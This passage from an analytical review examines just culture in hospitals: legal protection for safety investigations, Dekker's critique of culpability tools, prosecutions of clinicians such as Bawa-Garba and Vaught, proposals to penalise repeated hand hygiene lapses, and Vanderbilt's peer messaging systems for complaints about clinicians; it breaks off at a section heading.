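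Parliament gave much stronger protection to evidence held by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in 2023. HSSIB investigates selected safety problems across England and does not assign blame or liability. Its staff generally may not disclose what witnesses tell them, and unlawful disclosure is a crime. Anyone who wants the material for legal proceedings must normally persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the risk of deterring future witnesses. But HSSIB examines only a few topics a year, so most staff who make a mistake will never speak to its investigators. In 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them.

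Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send their analyses of errors to approved patient safety organisations, and the law generally keeps this material out of lawsuits and disciplinary hearings. It also forbids hospitals to punish employees for reporting to these organisations in good faith. But the law does not protect medical records or other information that exists independently of the analysis, so a prosecutor can still use the patient's chart, the log of a drug-dispensing machine and whatever a nurse tells the police.

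### Who draws the line

Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argued that line-drawing procedures falsely assume that culpability is a property of the act and that the right questions will reveal it. In his view, people create culpability when they choose how to describe an event. He gave the example of a British surgeon in New Zealand, whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died during or soon after operations. The deaths could also be evidence that the country did not properly check the skills of surgeons from abroad, or that the hospital had a staffing problem, since the surgeon testified that medical students had assisted instead of regular junior staff. Each description suggests a different remedy, and only describing the deaths as manslaughter leads to a criminal trial.

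Dekker found the same difficulty in Reason's questions. Calling an act a violation implies that the rule was right and the worker wrong, although staff often have to adapt written rules to get the work done. Whether someone's training was deficient depends on the standard the investigator applies. So Dekker thought that who had the power to draw the line mattered more than where an organisation drew it. For instance, a manager who left a ward short of nurses has an interest in finding that one of them was careless.

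The argument is strong for Reason's grey area but weaker for extreme cases. A feud with a supervisor may help explain why a technologist forged a colleague's initials, but the forgery is hard to describe as anything but dishonest. Dekker did not want to abolish accountability, but he opposed the penalties Wachter and Pronovost proposed in 2009. He accepted that people can judge culpability, but objected to guidance that presents the judgement as the discovery of a fact.

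Researchers have found evidence that people who use the same categories often disagree, and that facts unrelated to the clinician's choices affect their verdicts, both of which should happen if Dekker is right.

### How outcomes and opinions change the verdict

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested for it with 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the outcome, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the versions between two sets and had 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, judge the care.

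The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Caplan and colleagues asked for a general opinion about the care, so they did not show that a manager using a decision tree would be equally biased. But answering a decision tree's questions, such as whether colleagues would have acted the same way, requires much the same kind of opinion. Telling someone to ignore the outcome may do little to help if they already know that the patient died.

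The most direct evidence on agreement comes from a Spanish study, *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026). In it, 449 people, including doctors, nurses, managers, journalists and patient representatives, watched short animated videos of realistic incidents. They were given definitions of honest error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, and used them to classify what the characters did. The researchers had already agreed on a reference answer for each act.

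Participants matched the reference answer in 48.4% of 2,610 classifications, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. They did best on reckless behaviour (67.4%), followed by honest error (48.3%) and at-risk behaviour (46.0%). Failing to check a patient's identity was among the acts they were most likely to call reckless, although Marx had used a similar lapse, not confirming two patient identifiers, as an example of at-risk behaviour. On that evidence, the nurse who skipped the scan could face discipline or coaching depending on who classified the act.

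These results probably understate how well a trained panel would do. The researchers chose incidents near the boundaries between categories, excluded people who had served on patient safety committees, and gave participants definitions rather than a sequence of questions. The reference answers were only the researchers' consensus. On the other hand, Lorenzo and colleagues left out fatal outcomes to avoid distorting the judgements, whereas hospitals have to judge fatal incidents too.

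Specialists reviewing cases in their own field may agree more. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 incidents and agreed more often than expected by chance on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. Those questions are easier to agree on than whether a colleague was reckless, which requires a view of what the colleague knew.

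Even professional advisers disagree about whether at-risk behaviour can justify discipline. *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), an article by the law firm Bevan Brittan, discusses a public inquiry's criticism of how rarely the NHS holds individuals to account. It lists at-risk behaviour among the kinds of conduct that may justify discipline, whereas ECRI considers it unjust to punish such behaviour.

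### When courts reach a different answer

A hospital's verdict does not bind a prosecutor, a jury or a professional regulator. They apply their own tests, and under some of them, people can be punished even if they did not realise they were taking a risk.

Six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician treating him, had not recognised how ill he was. She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague. The consultant was away from the hospital for much of the day, and a computer failure delayed blood results. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge imposed a suspended prison sentence. Prosecutors of this offence have to prove that the care was exceptionally bad and the risk of death obvious. They do not have to prove that the doctor was aware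 of the risk, whereas Marx's definition of recklessness requires that awareness.

The professional bodies then disagreed about whether she could remain a doctor. A tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended her for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August, ruling that the tribunal and the jury had different questions to answer. Many doctors said that they could have made the same mistakes in her place, in effect applying an informal substitution test, but the prosecution's medical experts had testified that her care fell far below a competent doctor's.

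The Bawa-Garba case led to a government review of how the law treats doctors whose patients die. NHS England adopted that review's description of a just culture, which holds people to account for "gross negligence or deliberate acts". The official English definition therefore allows a prosecution like Bawa-Garba's, although Marx's categories do not obviously do so.

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, meant to give 75-year-old Charlene Murphey a sedative before a scan in December 2017. She could not find the drug in an automated dispensing cabinet, used an override to widen the search and took out vecuronium, which paralyses muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and Murphey died. Nurses at the hospital often used overrides, and the imaging area had no bar-code scanner. Vaught admitted the mistake immediately. The hospital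 dismissed her. Officials at first decided not to act, but the state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021.

In 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Under Marx's scheme, picking the wrong drug was a human error, and the routine use of an override looks like at-risk behaviour. Ignoring so many warnings is harder to classify, and the prosecution called it reckless. If a hospital had likewise not found her reckless, the scheme would have called for coaching or consolation, but in a Tennessee court negligence was enough for a conviction.

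Such cases are rare but not new. Dekker describes a Wisconsin nurse who faced up to six years in prison in 2006 after giving a teenager in labour an epidural painkiller instead of penicillin. He also cites a 50% drop in incident reports after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. A single example from another industry cannot show how nurses responded to Vaught's conviction, but it does suggest that one trial can undo a hospital's promises of fair treatment. European law barred governments from prosecuting people who report aviation incidents except in cases of gross negligence, but Dekker notes that the same governments' courts decide what counts as gross negligence.

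### What defenders of the tools reply

Defenders argue that managers will separate honest error from culpable conduct with or without a tool, and will do it worse without one. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, an account from the hospital group Fairview Health Services in Minnesota, describes staff frustrated by leaders' apparently inconsistent decisions. Fairview adopted just culture to make managers look at people's choices instead of how bad the outcome was. NHS England likewise expected its guide to reduce unconscious bias. In another PSNet interview, Wachter described just culture as a practical way to balance systems thinking with the need to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, which does not require a complete theory of justice.

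Reason gave another argument for separating culpable conduct from honest error. Front-line staff usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and a disciplinary system loses credibility if those people never face consequences. Habitual rule-breakers may also endanger their colleagues.

These are good reasons to prefer a structured decision to one made in anger. They do not show that the tools make decisions more consistent, which would require comparing managers who use a tool with managers who judge the same cases without one. Hospitals can partly answer Dekker's objection by choosing carefully who decides. NHS England requires two people with different expertise to make the decision, and its Being fair tool now begins with three of Dekker's questions: who is hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it. A hospital could also hide the patient's outcome from the colleagues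 who answer the substitution test, which would directly address the bias Caplan found.

Marx conceded much of Dekker's point about social judgement. In the PSNet interview, he said that nobody can simply proclaim what is reckless, because that depends on the local culture. A hospital could declare it reckless for a surgeon to skip the time-out, a pause before an operation to confirm the patient and the procedure. But if managers did nothing when a surgeon skipped it, staff would conclude that the hospital did not mean it, and skipping the time-out would go back to being at-risk behaviour.

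## Penalties for clinicians who repeatedly break safety rules

Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University believed that Marx's warning about rules that managers never enforce applied to most hospitals in 2009. In the New England Journal of Medicine that October, they proposed suspending clinicians, including senior doctors, who repeatedly ignored a few well-established safety practices. Their main example was hand hygiene, which means washing the hands or rubbing them with alcohol gel before and after contact with a patient.

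### The argument for penalties

The first premise is that no-blame culture is a means to safer care. In passages that Wachter reprinted on The Health Care Blog (2009), he and his coauthor called it a tool, not "a moral imperative". On this premise, hospitals have no reason to keep using it for a practice that it fails to make safer.

The second premise is that certain practices work, and that patients die when staff omit them. According to Infection Control Today's *Preventing medical errors*, the pair cited an estimated 100,000 American deaths a year from infections that patients caught during treatment, and 4,000 operations a year on the wrong part of the body. These figures show that the problems are serious, but they don't measure how many deaths penalties would prevent. Cleaner hands, for example, stop only some infections, because patients catch them in many ways.

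Third, hospitals had already fixed the system. According to Neerukonda's summary of the article in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (2011), some had spent up to a decade on publicity campaigns, support from senior managers and conveniently placed gel dispensers. Yet staff at most hospitals still cleaned their hands on only 30% to 70% of the occasions when they should have, and rates above 80% were rare.

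Wachter and Pronovost concluded that the remaining hand hygiene failures were mostly a problem of accountability. A doctor who knows the rule and has gel within reach but doesn't use it has made a choice, and people choose differently when there are consequences.

The argument is weak where it infers an individual's choice from a hospital's average. A rate of 60% could mean that a few people never clean their hands, or that nearly everyone often forgets. Wachter's own blog post grouped choosing with forgetting, referring to people who "choose not to (or forget to)" follow safety practices. He was clearer in an interview with Today's Hospitalist, *Is it time to put “no blame” in the corner?* (2009), where he said that penalties were for people who kept ignoring a sensible rule after warnings and education, not for the occasional slips of hard-working staff.

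### The conditions and the proposed penalties

The proposal came with conditions, which Wachter restated in *Personal accountability in healthcare*. A hospital should consider penalties only when all six hold:

1. The safety problem is important.
2. Strong evidence shows that the practice reduces harm.
3. The hospital has taught clinicians about the practice and the evidence for it.
4. The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and has dealt with any unexpected side effects.
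5. Clinicians understand which behaviour they will have to answer for.
6. The hospital has a fair and transparent way to check who complies.

Warnings and counselling also had to come first. After that, according to Infection Control Today, someone who persistently failed to clean their hands would undergo retraining and lose the right to treat patients for a week, without pay. A surgeon who repeatedly skipped the time-out would undergo retraining and spend two weeks out of the operating theatre, also without pay. Clinicians who repeatedly failed to use and sign the checklist for inserting catheters would face a similar penalty.

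People told Wachter that he would have to dismiss half the medical staff. He replied that a hospital would probably have to suspend one doctor "and then you'll be done". This was a guess about deterrence, and he told Today's Hospitalist that he knew of no hospital that used such penalties, except where regulators required them for lapses such as unsigned discharge summaries.

### Doctors, nurses and outside regulators

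Wachter's hospital would have suspended him for leaving those summaries unsigned, but he could have gone five years without cleaning his hands and faced no consequences. He thought hospitals were especially lenient with doctors, and *Personal accountability in healthcare* explains why. American hospitals employed their nurses, but most doctors were self-employed and brought in patients and revenue. A hospital that annoyed a surgeon could lose the surgeon's patients to a competitor. Some hospitals had disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour but still excused doctors. Wachter and Pronovost wanted the same consequences for doctors, nurses and technicians, whoever employed them. This explanation for leniency towards doctors fits England less well, since NHS trusts employ most hospital doctors.

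Wachter contrasted this leniency with aviation. The airline captain Chesley Sullenberger told him that if a pilot refused to complete the pre-flight checklist, the co-pilot would not agree to take off, and the airline would dismiss the pilot. The comparison suits the surgical time-out better than hand hygiene. Pilots complete the checklist once before take-off, with a colleague in the next seat, whereas a nurse may need to clean their hands dozens of times in a shift, often with nobody watching.

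The article also warned that if the profession did not enforce its own rules, regulators and legislators would see "no blame" as "guild behavior", a way for doctors to protect one another, and would step in with lawsuits, regulations and payment rules. Wachter later supported this warning with a 2010 survey on self-policing. More than two-thirds of doctors thought they had a duty to report an impaired or incompetent colleague, but a third of those who knew of one had not done so.

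By 2012 outside pressure had grown, though most of it fell on hospitals rather than individual doctors. Hospitals passed it down to their departments and sometimes to individual clinicians. This does not show that self-enforcement would have kept regulators away.

### Whether breaking a rule is a free choice

*'Broken hospital windows'* (Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite, 2018) describes another theory of violations, published by Amalberti, Vincent and two colleagues in 2006, that puts more weight on workload and local habits. Staff under pressure trade some safety for speed. When nothing goes wrong, colleagues and managers tolerate the shortcut, then come to depend on it, and the ward drifts into a state known in the theory as "normal illegal". Someone who breaks the rule there is doing what everyone else does. Punishing that person leaves the pressure in place, so the next person on the rota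 will take the same shortcut.

Members of the same group observed such a drift at a French military hospital. The chief anaesthetist had introduced a rule requiring colleagues to write down, the day before surgery, which drugs they planned to use and how they would keep the patient's airway open. They recorded 62% of the required items before the rule and 78% just after it, but a year later the rate was almost back to where it began. One anaesthetist ignored the rule throughout. Colleagues who had followed it at first also stopped, especially for emergencies and for Sunday visits, when one person had to see all of Monday's patients. Suspending the anaesthetist who never followed the rule would not have reduced that Sunday workload.

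But this rule would not have met Wachter and Pronovost's conditions for penalties. The evidence for it was weak, following it was not always easy, and the hospital neither sent reminders nor gave feedback. The study supports checking those conditions strictly more than it counts against penalties for rules that meet them. Amalberti's group did not rule out discipline either. They thought hospitals could manage violations but never eliminate them, and recommended relaxing some rules, strengthening control by peers and restraining dangerous individuals.

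Staff gave mixed reasons for lapses in hand hygiene. Churruca and colleagues cite interviews in which hospital workers mentioned sore, dry hands, lack of time, and discomfort about correcting a colleague. Junior staff copied their seniors. A hospital can address sore hands and staffing. The copying is a reason to begin enforcement with senior doctors, as Wachter wanted.

Recent figures also suggest that access to gel is not the whole problem. *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers* (2026) reports 9,767 observations at one large hospital. Staff cleaned their hands 85% of the time after exposure to blood or other body fluids, but only 50% of the time before touching a patient. They may take more care to protect themselves than patients, though blood on their hands also reminds them to wash. Doctors complied 73% of the time, nurses 82% and support staff 39%. Support staff also used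 the correct technique least often, so they probably need training before anyone considers discipline.

### Who chooses the rules, and what staff hide

Two letters in the journal in January 2010 criticised the proposal on different grounds. Dekker and Hugh (2010) reported that in a two-year study at a large facility, penalties had not deterred the unwanted behaviour but had led staff to conceal it, which left managers able to hold fewer people to account. They reported that intervention by peers had worked better. They also repeated Dekker's question about who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and noted that experts were still unsure exactly when and how staff should wash their hands.

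The letter contains no figures or information on whether the facility was a hospital. The study it cites was about how an organisation learned from incidents, and incident reporting depends on staff coming forward. An observer, however, doesn't need a doctor's cooperation to see whether the doctor uses the gel. Concealment is therefore a stronger objection to penalties for errors that only the clinician knows about than to penalties for not using the gel. It is also a stronger objection to penalties for not signing a checklist, since a clinician can sign the form without doing the checks.

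Harry Peled, a doctor in California, asked in the other letter who decides what counts as a safety practice. Safety campaigners had pressed intensive care units to keep patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, and told doctors who objected that they were behind the evidence. A large trial then found that patients treated this way died more often than those with looser control. Hospitals that suspended doctors for objecting would have punished them for a correct judgment.

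Wachter and Pronovost conceded most of this. They replied that hospitals should penalize violations of very few practices, and only those that were relatively easy to follow, had strong and lasting evidence behind them, and had not improved enough by other means. They included hand hygiene but not blood sugar targets. Their only answer to the charge that penalties would make things worse was that the existing approach guaranteed poor compliance, which is a reason to try something new but not evidence that suspensions work.

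### How to identify repeat offenders fairly

Everyone occasionally misses an opportunity to clean their hands, so a hospital needs to know how often each person does so, and a small sample can mislead. Suppose a hospital penalises anyone who misses at least two of ten observed opportunities. A nurse who complies 90% of the time would still have about a one in four chance of being penalised, while a colleague who complies only 60% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of avoiding the penalty.

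Hospitals seldom have even ten observations of each staff member. A typical programme might make 20 observations a month on a ward, which is enough to compare wards but too few to justify suspending anyone. If 40 people work on the ward, an observer sees each of them about once every two months and would need 20 months to collect ten observations per person.

Who observes clinicians also matters. In their reply to Dekker and Hugh, Wachter and Pronovost acknowledged that colleagues dislike informing on each other, particularly when there are penalties, and suggested video cameras, computerised alerts and secret observers. Secret observers see more typical behaviour, but they cannot correct it without revealing themselves. *Effectiveness of a Ward level target accountability strategy for hand hygiene* (2019) lists this loss of secrecy as a drawback of auditing individuals, along with doubts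 about whether hospitals choose fairly whom to watch.

Electronic systems could record far more opportunities for hand cleaning. *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities* (2026) reports little discussion of using such records for punishment, but does not rule it out on ethical grounds, given the importance of patient safety. It questions whether records could show whose unwashed hands caused a particular infection, because germs travel by many routes and the time between contact and illness varies. A hospital could therefore use the records to judge how often someone cleaned their hands, but not to blame that person for a patient's death.

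### What happened at Vanderbilt

The best-known attempt at enforcement took place at Vanderbilt, the hospital in the Vaught case. *Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence* (Talbot, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) compares two phases of the attempt with the preceding years, but not with another hospital.

| Period | What the hospital did | Compliance, all locations | Compliance, inpatient areas |
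|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to May 2009 | Yearly training, awareness events, some observation | Not measured | 52% |
| June 2009 to October 2010 | Far more observation, targets for leaders, a financial rebate, posters | 75% | 67% |
| November 2010 to August 2012 | Immediate feedback from observers, escalating action against units with low compliance | 89% | 87% |

Observers recorded 109,988 opportunities in the second and third periods. The reported rise from 52% to 89% overstates the first phase's success because the early figure covers only inpatient areas, while the later ones include outpatient clinics, where staff complied more often. In inpatient areas alone, compliance rose by 15 percentage points in the first phase and by 20 in the second. Compliance was already rising when the second phase began, so some of those 20 points may be due to the earlier changes.

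Money probably explains little of the second rise. Departments could recover up to 2.5% of their yearly malpractice premiums, or $250 on a $10,000 premium, if the whole medical centre met its hand hygiene targets. The payment went to the department, and one person's behaviour barely affected it. As the targets became harder, the share of the rebate that departments earned fell from 75% to 50%, yet compliance kept rising. Counting hand hygiene towards senior leaders' performance reviews and pay may have been a stronger incentive, but this too began in the first phase.

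The second phase added feedback and the threat of discipline. When observers saw someone miss an opportunity, they had a short, respectful conversation with them, whatever their rank. Leaders of units with low compliance received a confidential letter comparing them with other units. If nothing changed, the hospital involved their superiors, and finally demanded a corrective plan with deadlines and consequences. Talbot and colleagues write that several doctors and nurses faced action under the hospital's conduct policy, with full support from its leaders, but they report no suspensions or fines. Vanderbilt therefore tested feedback and pressure on managers, backed by the threat of discipline, rather than the penalties that Wachter and Pronovost had proposed.

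The measured compliance may also be too high. Observers who correct people are easy to recognise, and staff may clean their hands more carefully when they see one. Talbot and colleagues accepted that real compliance was probably lower.

Infections from devices such as catheters and ventilators fell as hand hygiene compliance rose, and compliance statistically accounted for 70% of the variation in monthly infection rates. But two things that change steadily over several years will correlate even if neither affects the other, and the hospital was running other infection programmes at the time. Talbot and colleagues did not claim that better hand hygiene had caused the fall.

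### Results from milder programmes

Other hospitals have improved, some without threatening individuals. Kirkland, Homa and colleagues (2012) studied a three-year programme that combined leadership and accountability with measurement, feedback, training, publicity and more hand gel. Hand hygiene compliance rose from 41% to 87%, and to 91% the year after. Infections fell by about 31%, from 4.8 to 3.3 per 1,000 days of patient care. *Staphylococcus aureus* infections that began in the operating theatre, which hand hygiene on the wards should hardly affect, rose while others fell. This makes it more likely that cleaner hands helped reduce infections. Doctors still reached only 78% compliance, compared with 93% for nurses.

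In 2013, managers at the University of North Carolina Hospitals replaced secret observers with a programme that asked all staff, from doctors to housekeepers, to watch one another's hand hygiene and correct lapses immediately. *Reduction of Healthcare-Associated Infections by Exceeding High Compliance with Hand Hygiene Practices* credits the programme with reducing infections in a hospital where compliance was already high. The 2019 study of ward targets also found a lasting improvement, mostly among nurses. A ward that missed its target for a third month was supposed to set up a task force, but no ward had to, because staff became concerned before then. Senior doctors moved between wards, so a ward's target put less pressure on them.

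Some hospitals now try rewards. In August 2024, a large veterans' hospital in Pittsburgh began giving staff points for hand hygiene, which they could exchange for stickers, a good parking space or lunch with senior managers (Kung, Clifford and colleagues, 2026, *Take 5*). Like Vanderbilt, the hospital combined several measures, including education and immediate feedback, so the effect of the rewards is hard to isolate.

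None of these programmes compared wards given feedback alone with wards given feedback plus penalties, so their results can't be used to measure what penalties add. They do show that hospitals can reach rates close to 90% without routine suspensions, which weakens the claim that penalties are necessary. That evidence is weaker for doctors, who had lower rates than nurses in several of the programmes and were the group Wachter most wanted to reach.

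### Which rules justify a penalty

*Compliance with basic rules* (Kœnig, Vandangeon-Derumez and colleagues, 2016), a study of rule-breaking at a hospital near Paris, offers a useful way to decide which rules managers can require everyone to follow strictly. It separates these basic rules from complex rules, which need interpretation. A basic rule meets four conditions: nobody disputes what it says, it works, a competent person can follow it without further instruction, and changing it would not disrupt much else. A stop sign is a basic rule. A speed limit is not, because drivers and police both treat it as approximate and disagree about the exceptions. Kœnig and colleagues thought that even basic rules needed training and good working conditions as well as discipline, and that sanctions were only one part of discipline.

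The surgical time-out fits this description best. It takes place once per operation, in front of the whole team, so a surgeon who repeatedly refuses is easy to identify. Clinicians and patients also see it as the strongest case for penalties. In *Responding to clinicians who fail to follow patient safety practices*, Trupin, Wachter and colleagues surveyed 183 doctors, nurses, medical students and patients at UCSF hospitals in 2011 and 2012. The odds that a respondent would support a fine, suspension or dismissal were about four times as high for skipping the time-out as for poor hand hygiene. Nurses and junior doctors were much less willing than patients to support penalties for any lapse. The sample was small, came from one university and included only 20 patients.

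Hand hygiene is a good candidate for penalties only in a simplified form. Vanderbilt trained staff in all five moments when the World Health Organization recommends cleaning the hands, but its observers checked only whether people did so on entering and leaving a patient's space. That version is almost as simple as a stop sign. A single miss should still not lead to a penalty, because an observer cannot tell whether the person forgot or chose not to comply. A reminder can help show which it was. A doctor who apologises and uses the gel had probably forgotten, while one who refuses, and does so again the next week, has made the kind of choice that Wachter and Pronovost had in mind. Even doctorrw (2009), a doctor who complained in the blog post *Patient safety 10 years after “To Err is Human”* that medicine had too much blame and too little accountability, supported consequences for stubborn,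 deliberate violations.

The argument for penalties fails for blood sugar targets and other treatment rules that depend on the patient or on unsettled evidence. It also fails for any rule that staff cannot follow on a busy shift, however good the evidence for it.

### Individuals, managers and institutions

In his 2012 paper, *Personal accountability in healthcare*, Wachter also asked who should answer for unsafe care. He worried that hospitals under outside pressure might push responsibility too far down to individuals. As an example of the opposite instinct, he described Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a senior nurse at a leading American hospital, who called in nurses after serious errors and asked whether they had made the error on purpose. If they said no, she told them the error was her fault, because she was responsible for creating safe systems.

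Her question works well for slips, but not for deliberate shortcuts. A nurse may choose to skip a scan because the scanner keeps failing, and then the manager may be more responsible than the nurse. Wachter cited a 2011 proposal by Bell and colleagues to hold the clinician, the team and the institution accountable together. He offered no formula for dividing responsibility among them, but suggested judging any arrangement by whether patients thought the hospital took errors seriously, staff felt fairly treated and, above all, care became safer.

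The paper's opening case shows that misconduct can fall outside the six conditions. A 36-year-old man, whom Wachter calls Scott Torrence, hit his head playing basketball and steadily worsened in a small rural hospital. A neurologist at a larger hospital twice refused to accept him. Another doctor there then took him in, but the neurologist declined to come and see him that night, and by morning Torrence had died of a stroke. Wachter considered the neurologist's conduct a personal failing, although better systems might also have helped. The neurologist had made a series of bad judgements, each with a medical reason attached, rather than breaking a simple rule that anyone audited. A hospital could recognise a pattern in such conduct only if patients and colleagues reported it.

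## Peer messages to clinicians with repeated complaints

Vanderbilt, the hospital behind the hand hygiene programme, runs two systems that look for patterns in reports about clinicians. The Patient Advocacy Reporting System (PARS) uses complaints from patients and their families, and the Co-Worker Observation Reporting System (CORS) uses reports from staff. Both rely on peer messaging, in which a trained colleague privately tells the clinician about the complaints. Discipline is a last resort for clinicians who don't change. According to *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule*, Vanderbilt's database of patient complaints covers more than 60,000 American doctors.

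### How a complaint becomes a message

PARS begins with unprompted complaints to a hospital's patient relations office. Pichert, Hoffman and colleagues describe how it works at Sanford Health, a mainly rural American hospital group with more than 1,400 doctors. Coders split each complaint into separate concerns, such as a late appointment or a hurried examination, and sort them into six categories. A proprietary formula turns four years of complaints into a risk score for each doctor, giving the latest year the most weight. Doctors with the highest scores, generally the top 3% to 8% of a medical group, get a visit from a fellow doctor who serves as a messenger.

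The messenger shows the doctor how the score compares with those of colleagues locally and nationally, and hands over the text of the complaints. The doctor then decides what to change. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports that messengers are told not to be "fixers". The designers expect most doctors to correct themselves once they see that they stand out. The doctor may also understand the cause of the complaints better than the messenger, for instance if the clinic books too many patients.

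CORS responds to single events. *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors* (Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a surgeon at a hospital that had found too many infections after one type of surgery. The hospital's plan to reduce them required surgeons to change gown and gloves partway through the operation. When a team member reminded the surgeon, he said it wasn't necessary and carried on, and a nurse filed an online report about him.

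A risk manager reads each report within two hours and refers any allegation of a crime or other egregious conduct to officials who can investigate it. Other reports go to a messenger, who should speak to the clinician within five working days, in what the programme calls a "cup of coffee" conversation. The surgeon told his messenger that the evidence for changing gowns was inconclusive. The messenger accepted that the evidence might be stronger for some steps than for others, reminded him that the plan had been agreed by consensus, and asked him to reconsider.

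Most reports are less closely tied to a safety rule. *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks* describes a random sample of 120 Vanderbilt reports, of which 60% concerned disrespectful or offensive communication. Nurses filed 70% of them.

The messenger does not investigate whether a report is accurate. According to Vanderbilt's training materials, the truth is hard to establish when people saw an event differently, and a real problem will show up as reports accumulate. The messenger therefore does not have to decide whether a particular act was an error, a shortcut or reckless, which is the hardest judgement to make with just culture tools. But the outcome then depends on how many reports colleagues choose to file.

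### The escalation pyramid

Vanderbilt draws its responses as a pyramid, with informal conversations at the bottom and discipline at the top. Department chairs decided by anonymous vote that three CORS reports in three years should count as a pattern. The table shows the results for 2012 to 2014, when Vanderbilt had 1,352 doctors and 674 advanced practice professionals, such as nurse practitioners and midwives.

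| Level | Trigger | Response | Clinicians | Share of all 2,026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | No reports | None | 1,802 | 88.9% |
| Single report | First or second report | Private conversation with a peer | 190 | 9.4% |
| Awareness | Three reports in three years | Meeting with the department chair or a delegate, who shows how the clinician compares with peers | 34 | 1.7% |
| Guided intervention | Further reports after the awareness meeting | Written plan from someone in authority | 2 | 0.1% |
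| Discipline | Clinician remains unwilling or unable to change | Formal corrective action | 0 | 0% |

The two people in guided intervention also appear in one of the rows above. Some people in the second row may not have had the conversation, since messengers delivered only 59 of 70 reports during a five-month check.

A guided plan may require a medical and psychological evaluation. Some doctors with many complaints turned out to have a serious illness or cognitive impairment, and suspending them without pay would have been the wrong remedy. PARS escalates more slowly than CORS, allowing two or three rounds of awareness visits before anyone in authority steps in. At Sanford, 124 doctors had received awareness visits by 2016, and five were in guided intervention.

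The 34 doctors with three or more CORS reports accounted for 42% of all reports about doctors. Chance alone would not explain this, because only about three doctors would have had that many reports if all had been equally likely to attract one. The differences may reflect doctors' working conditions as well as their character. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers* found that 9.1% of 35,120 American doctors had at least one report. Surgeons were the most likely to have one and doctors who treat children the least. Surgeons may behave worse, but they also do much of their work under pressure in front of a team.

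When a doctor blames the system for a complaint, Vanderbilt's messengers point out that colleagues in the same system receive none. This comparison resembles the substitution test, and it is fair only if those colleagues do similar work.

### Whether complaints identify riskier doctors

Complaints help to predict lawsuits. Among 645 doctors in a large American medical group between 1992 and 1998, those with more complaints were more likely to be sued, even after adjustment for how much clinical work they did. A model that predicted lawsuits from complaints, specialty, workload and sex had a concordance of 81%. This means it would rank a doctor who had been sued as riskier than one who had not about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a patient who dislikes a doctor may sue over an injury that another patient would forgive, so a lawsuit is weak evidence of unsafe care.

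Later studies looked at surgical complications instead. In *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk*, Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues (2017) followed 32,125 patients at seven academic medical centres. About 11% had a complication within 30 days. After adjustment, the rate was 13.9% higher for patients of surgeons in the top quarter for complaints than for patients of surgeons in the bottom quarter. That is a relative difference, so a rate of 10% would become about 11.4%.

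An overlapping group of researchers then did the same with reports from surgeons' coworkers. *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (Cooper, Spain and colleagues, 2019) covered 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at Vanderbilt and Stanford.

| Reports about the surgeon in the previous three years | Patients | Patients with a complication | Adjusted rate compared with no reports |
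|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,916 | 10.7% | |
| 1 to 3 | 2,650 | 12.6% | 14.3% higher |
| 4 or more | 2,087 | 14.1% | 11.9% higher |

The unadjusted rates rose steadily with the number of reports, but surgeons with four or more reports also had sicker patients and more contaminated wounds. After adjustment, their patients did no worse than those of surgeons with one to three reports. The overall result was only borderline significant (P = 0.05), and the data for surgeons with four or more reports were also consistent with no effect. The groups did not differ significantly in deaths, repeat operations or readmissions. The paper's estimate of a 31.7% higher risk for patients of the most-reported surgeons equals the gap between the unadjusted rates, so it includes the effect of treating sicker patients.

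A causal link is plausible, because staff who expect a surgeon to shout at them may keep quiet when they notice a problem. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomised simulation in which neonatal teams diagnosed and treated a baby less well after a consultant had been rude to them. But the researchers could not fully account for how many operations each surgeon did or how difficult those operations were. The Vanderbilt centre that runs PARS and CORS funded both studies, and many of the authors worked there. Neither study tested whether patients have fewer complications after their surgeon receives a message.

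### What happens after a message

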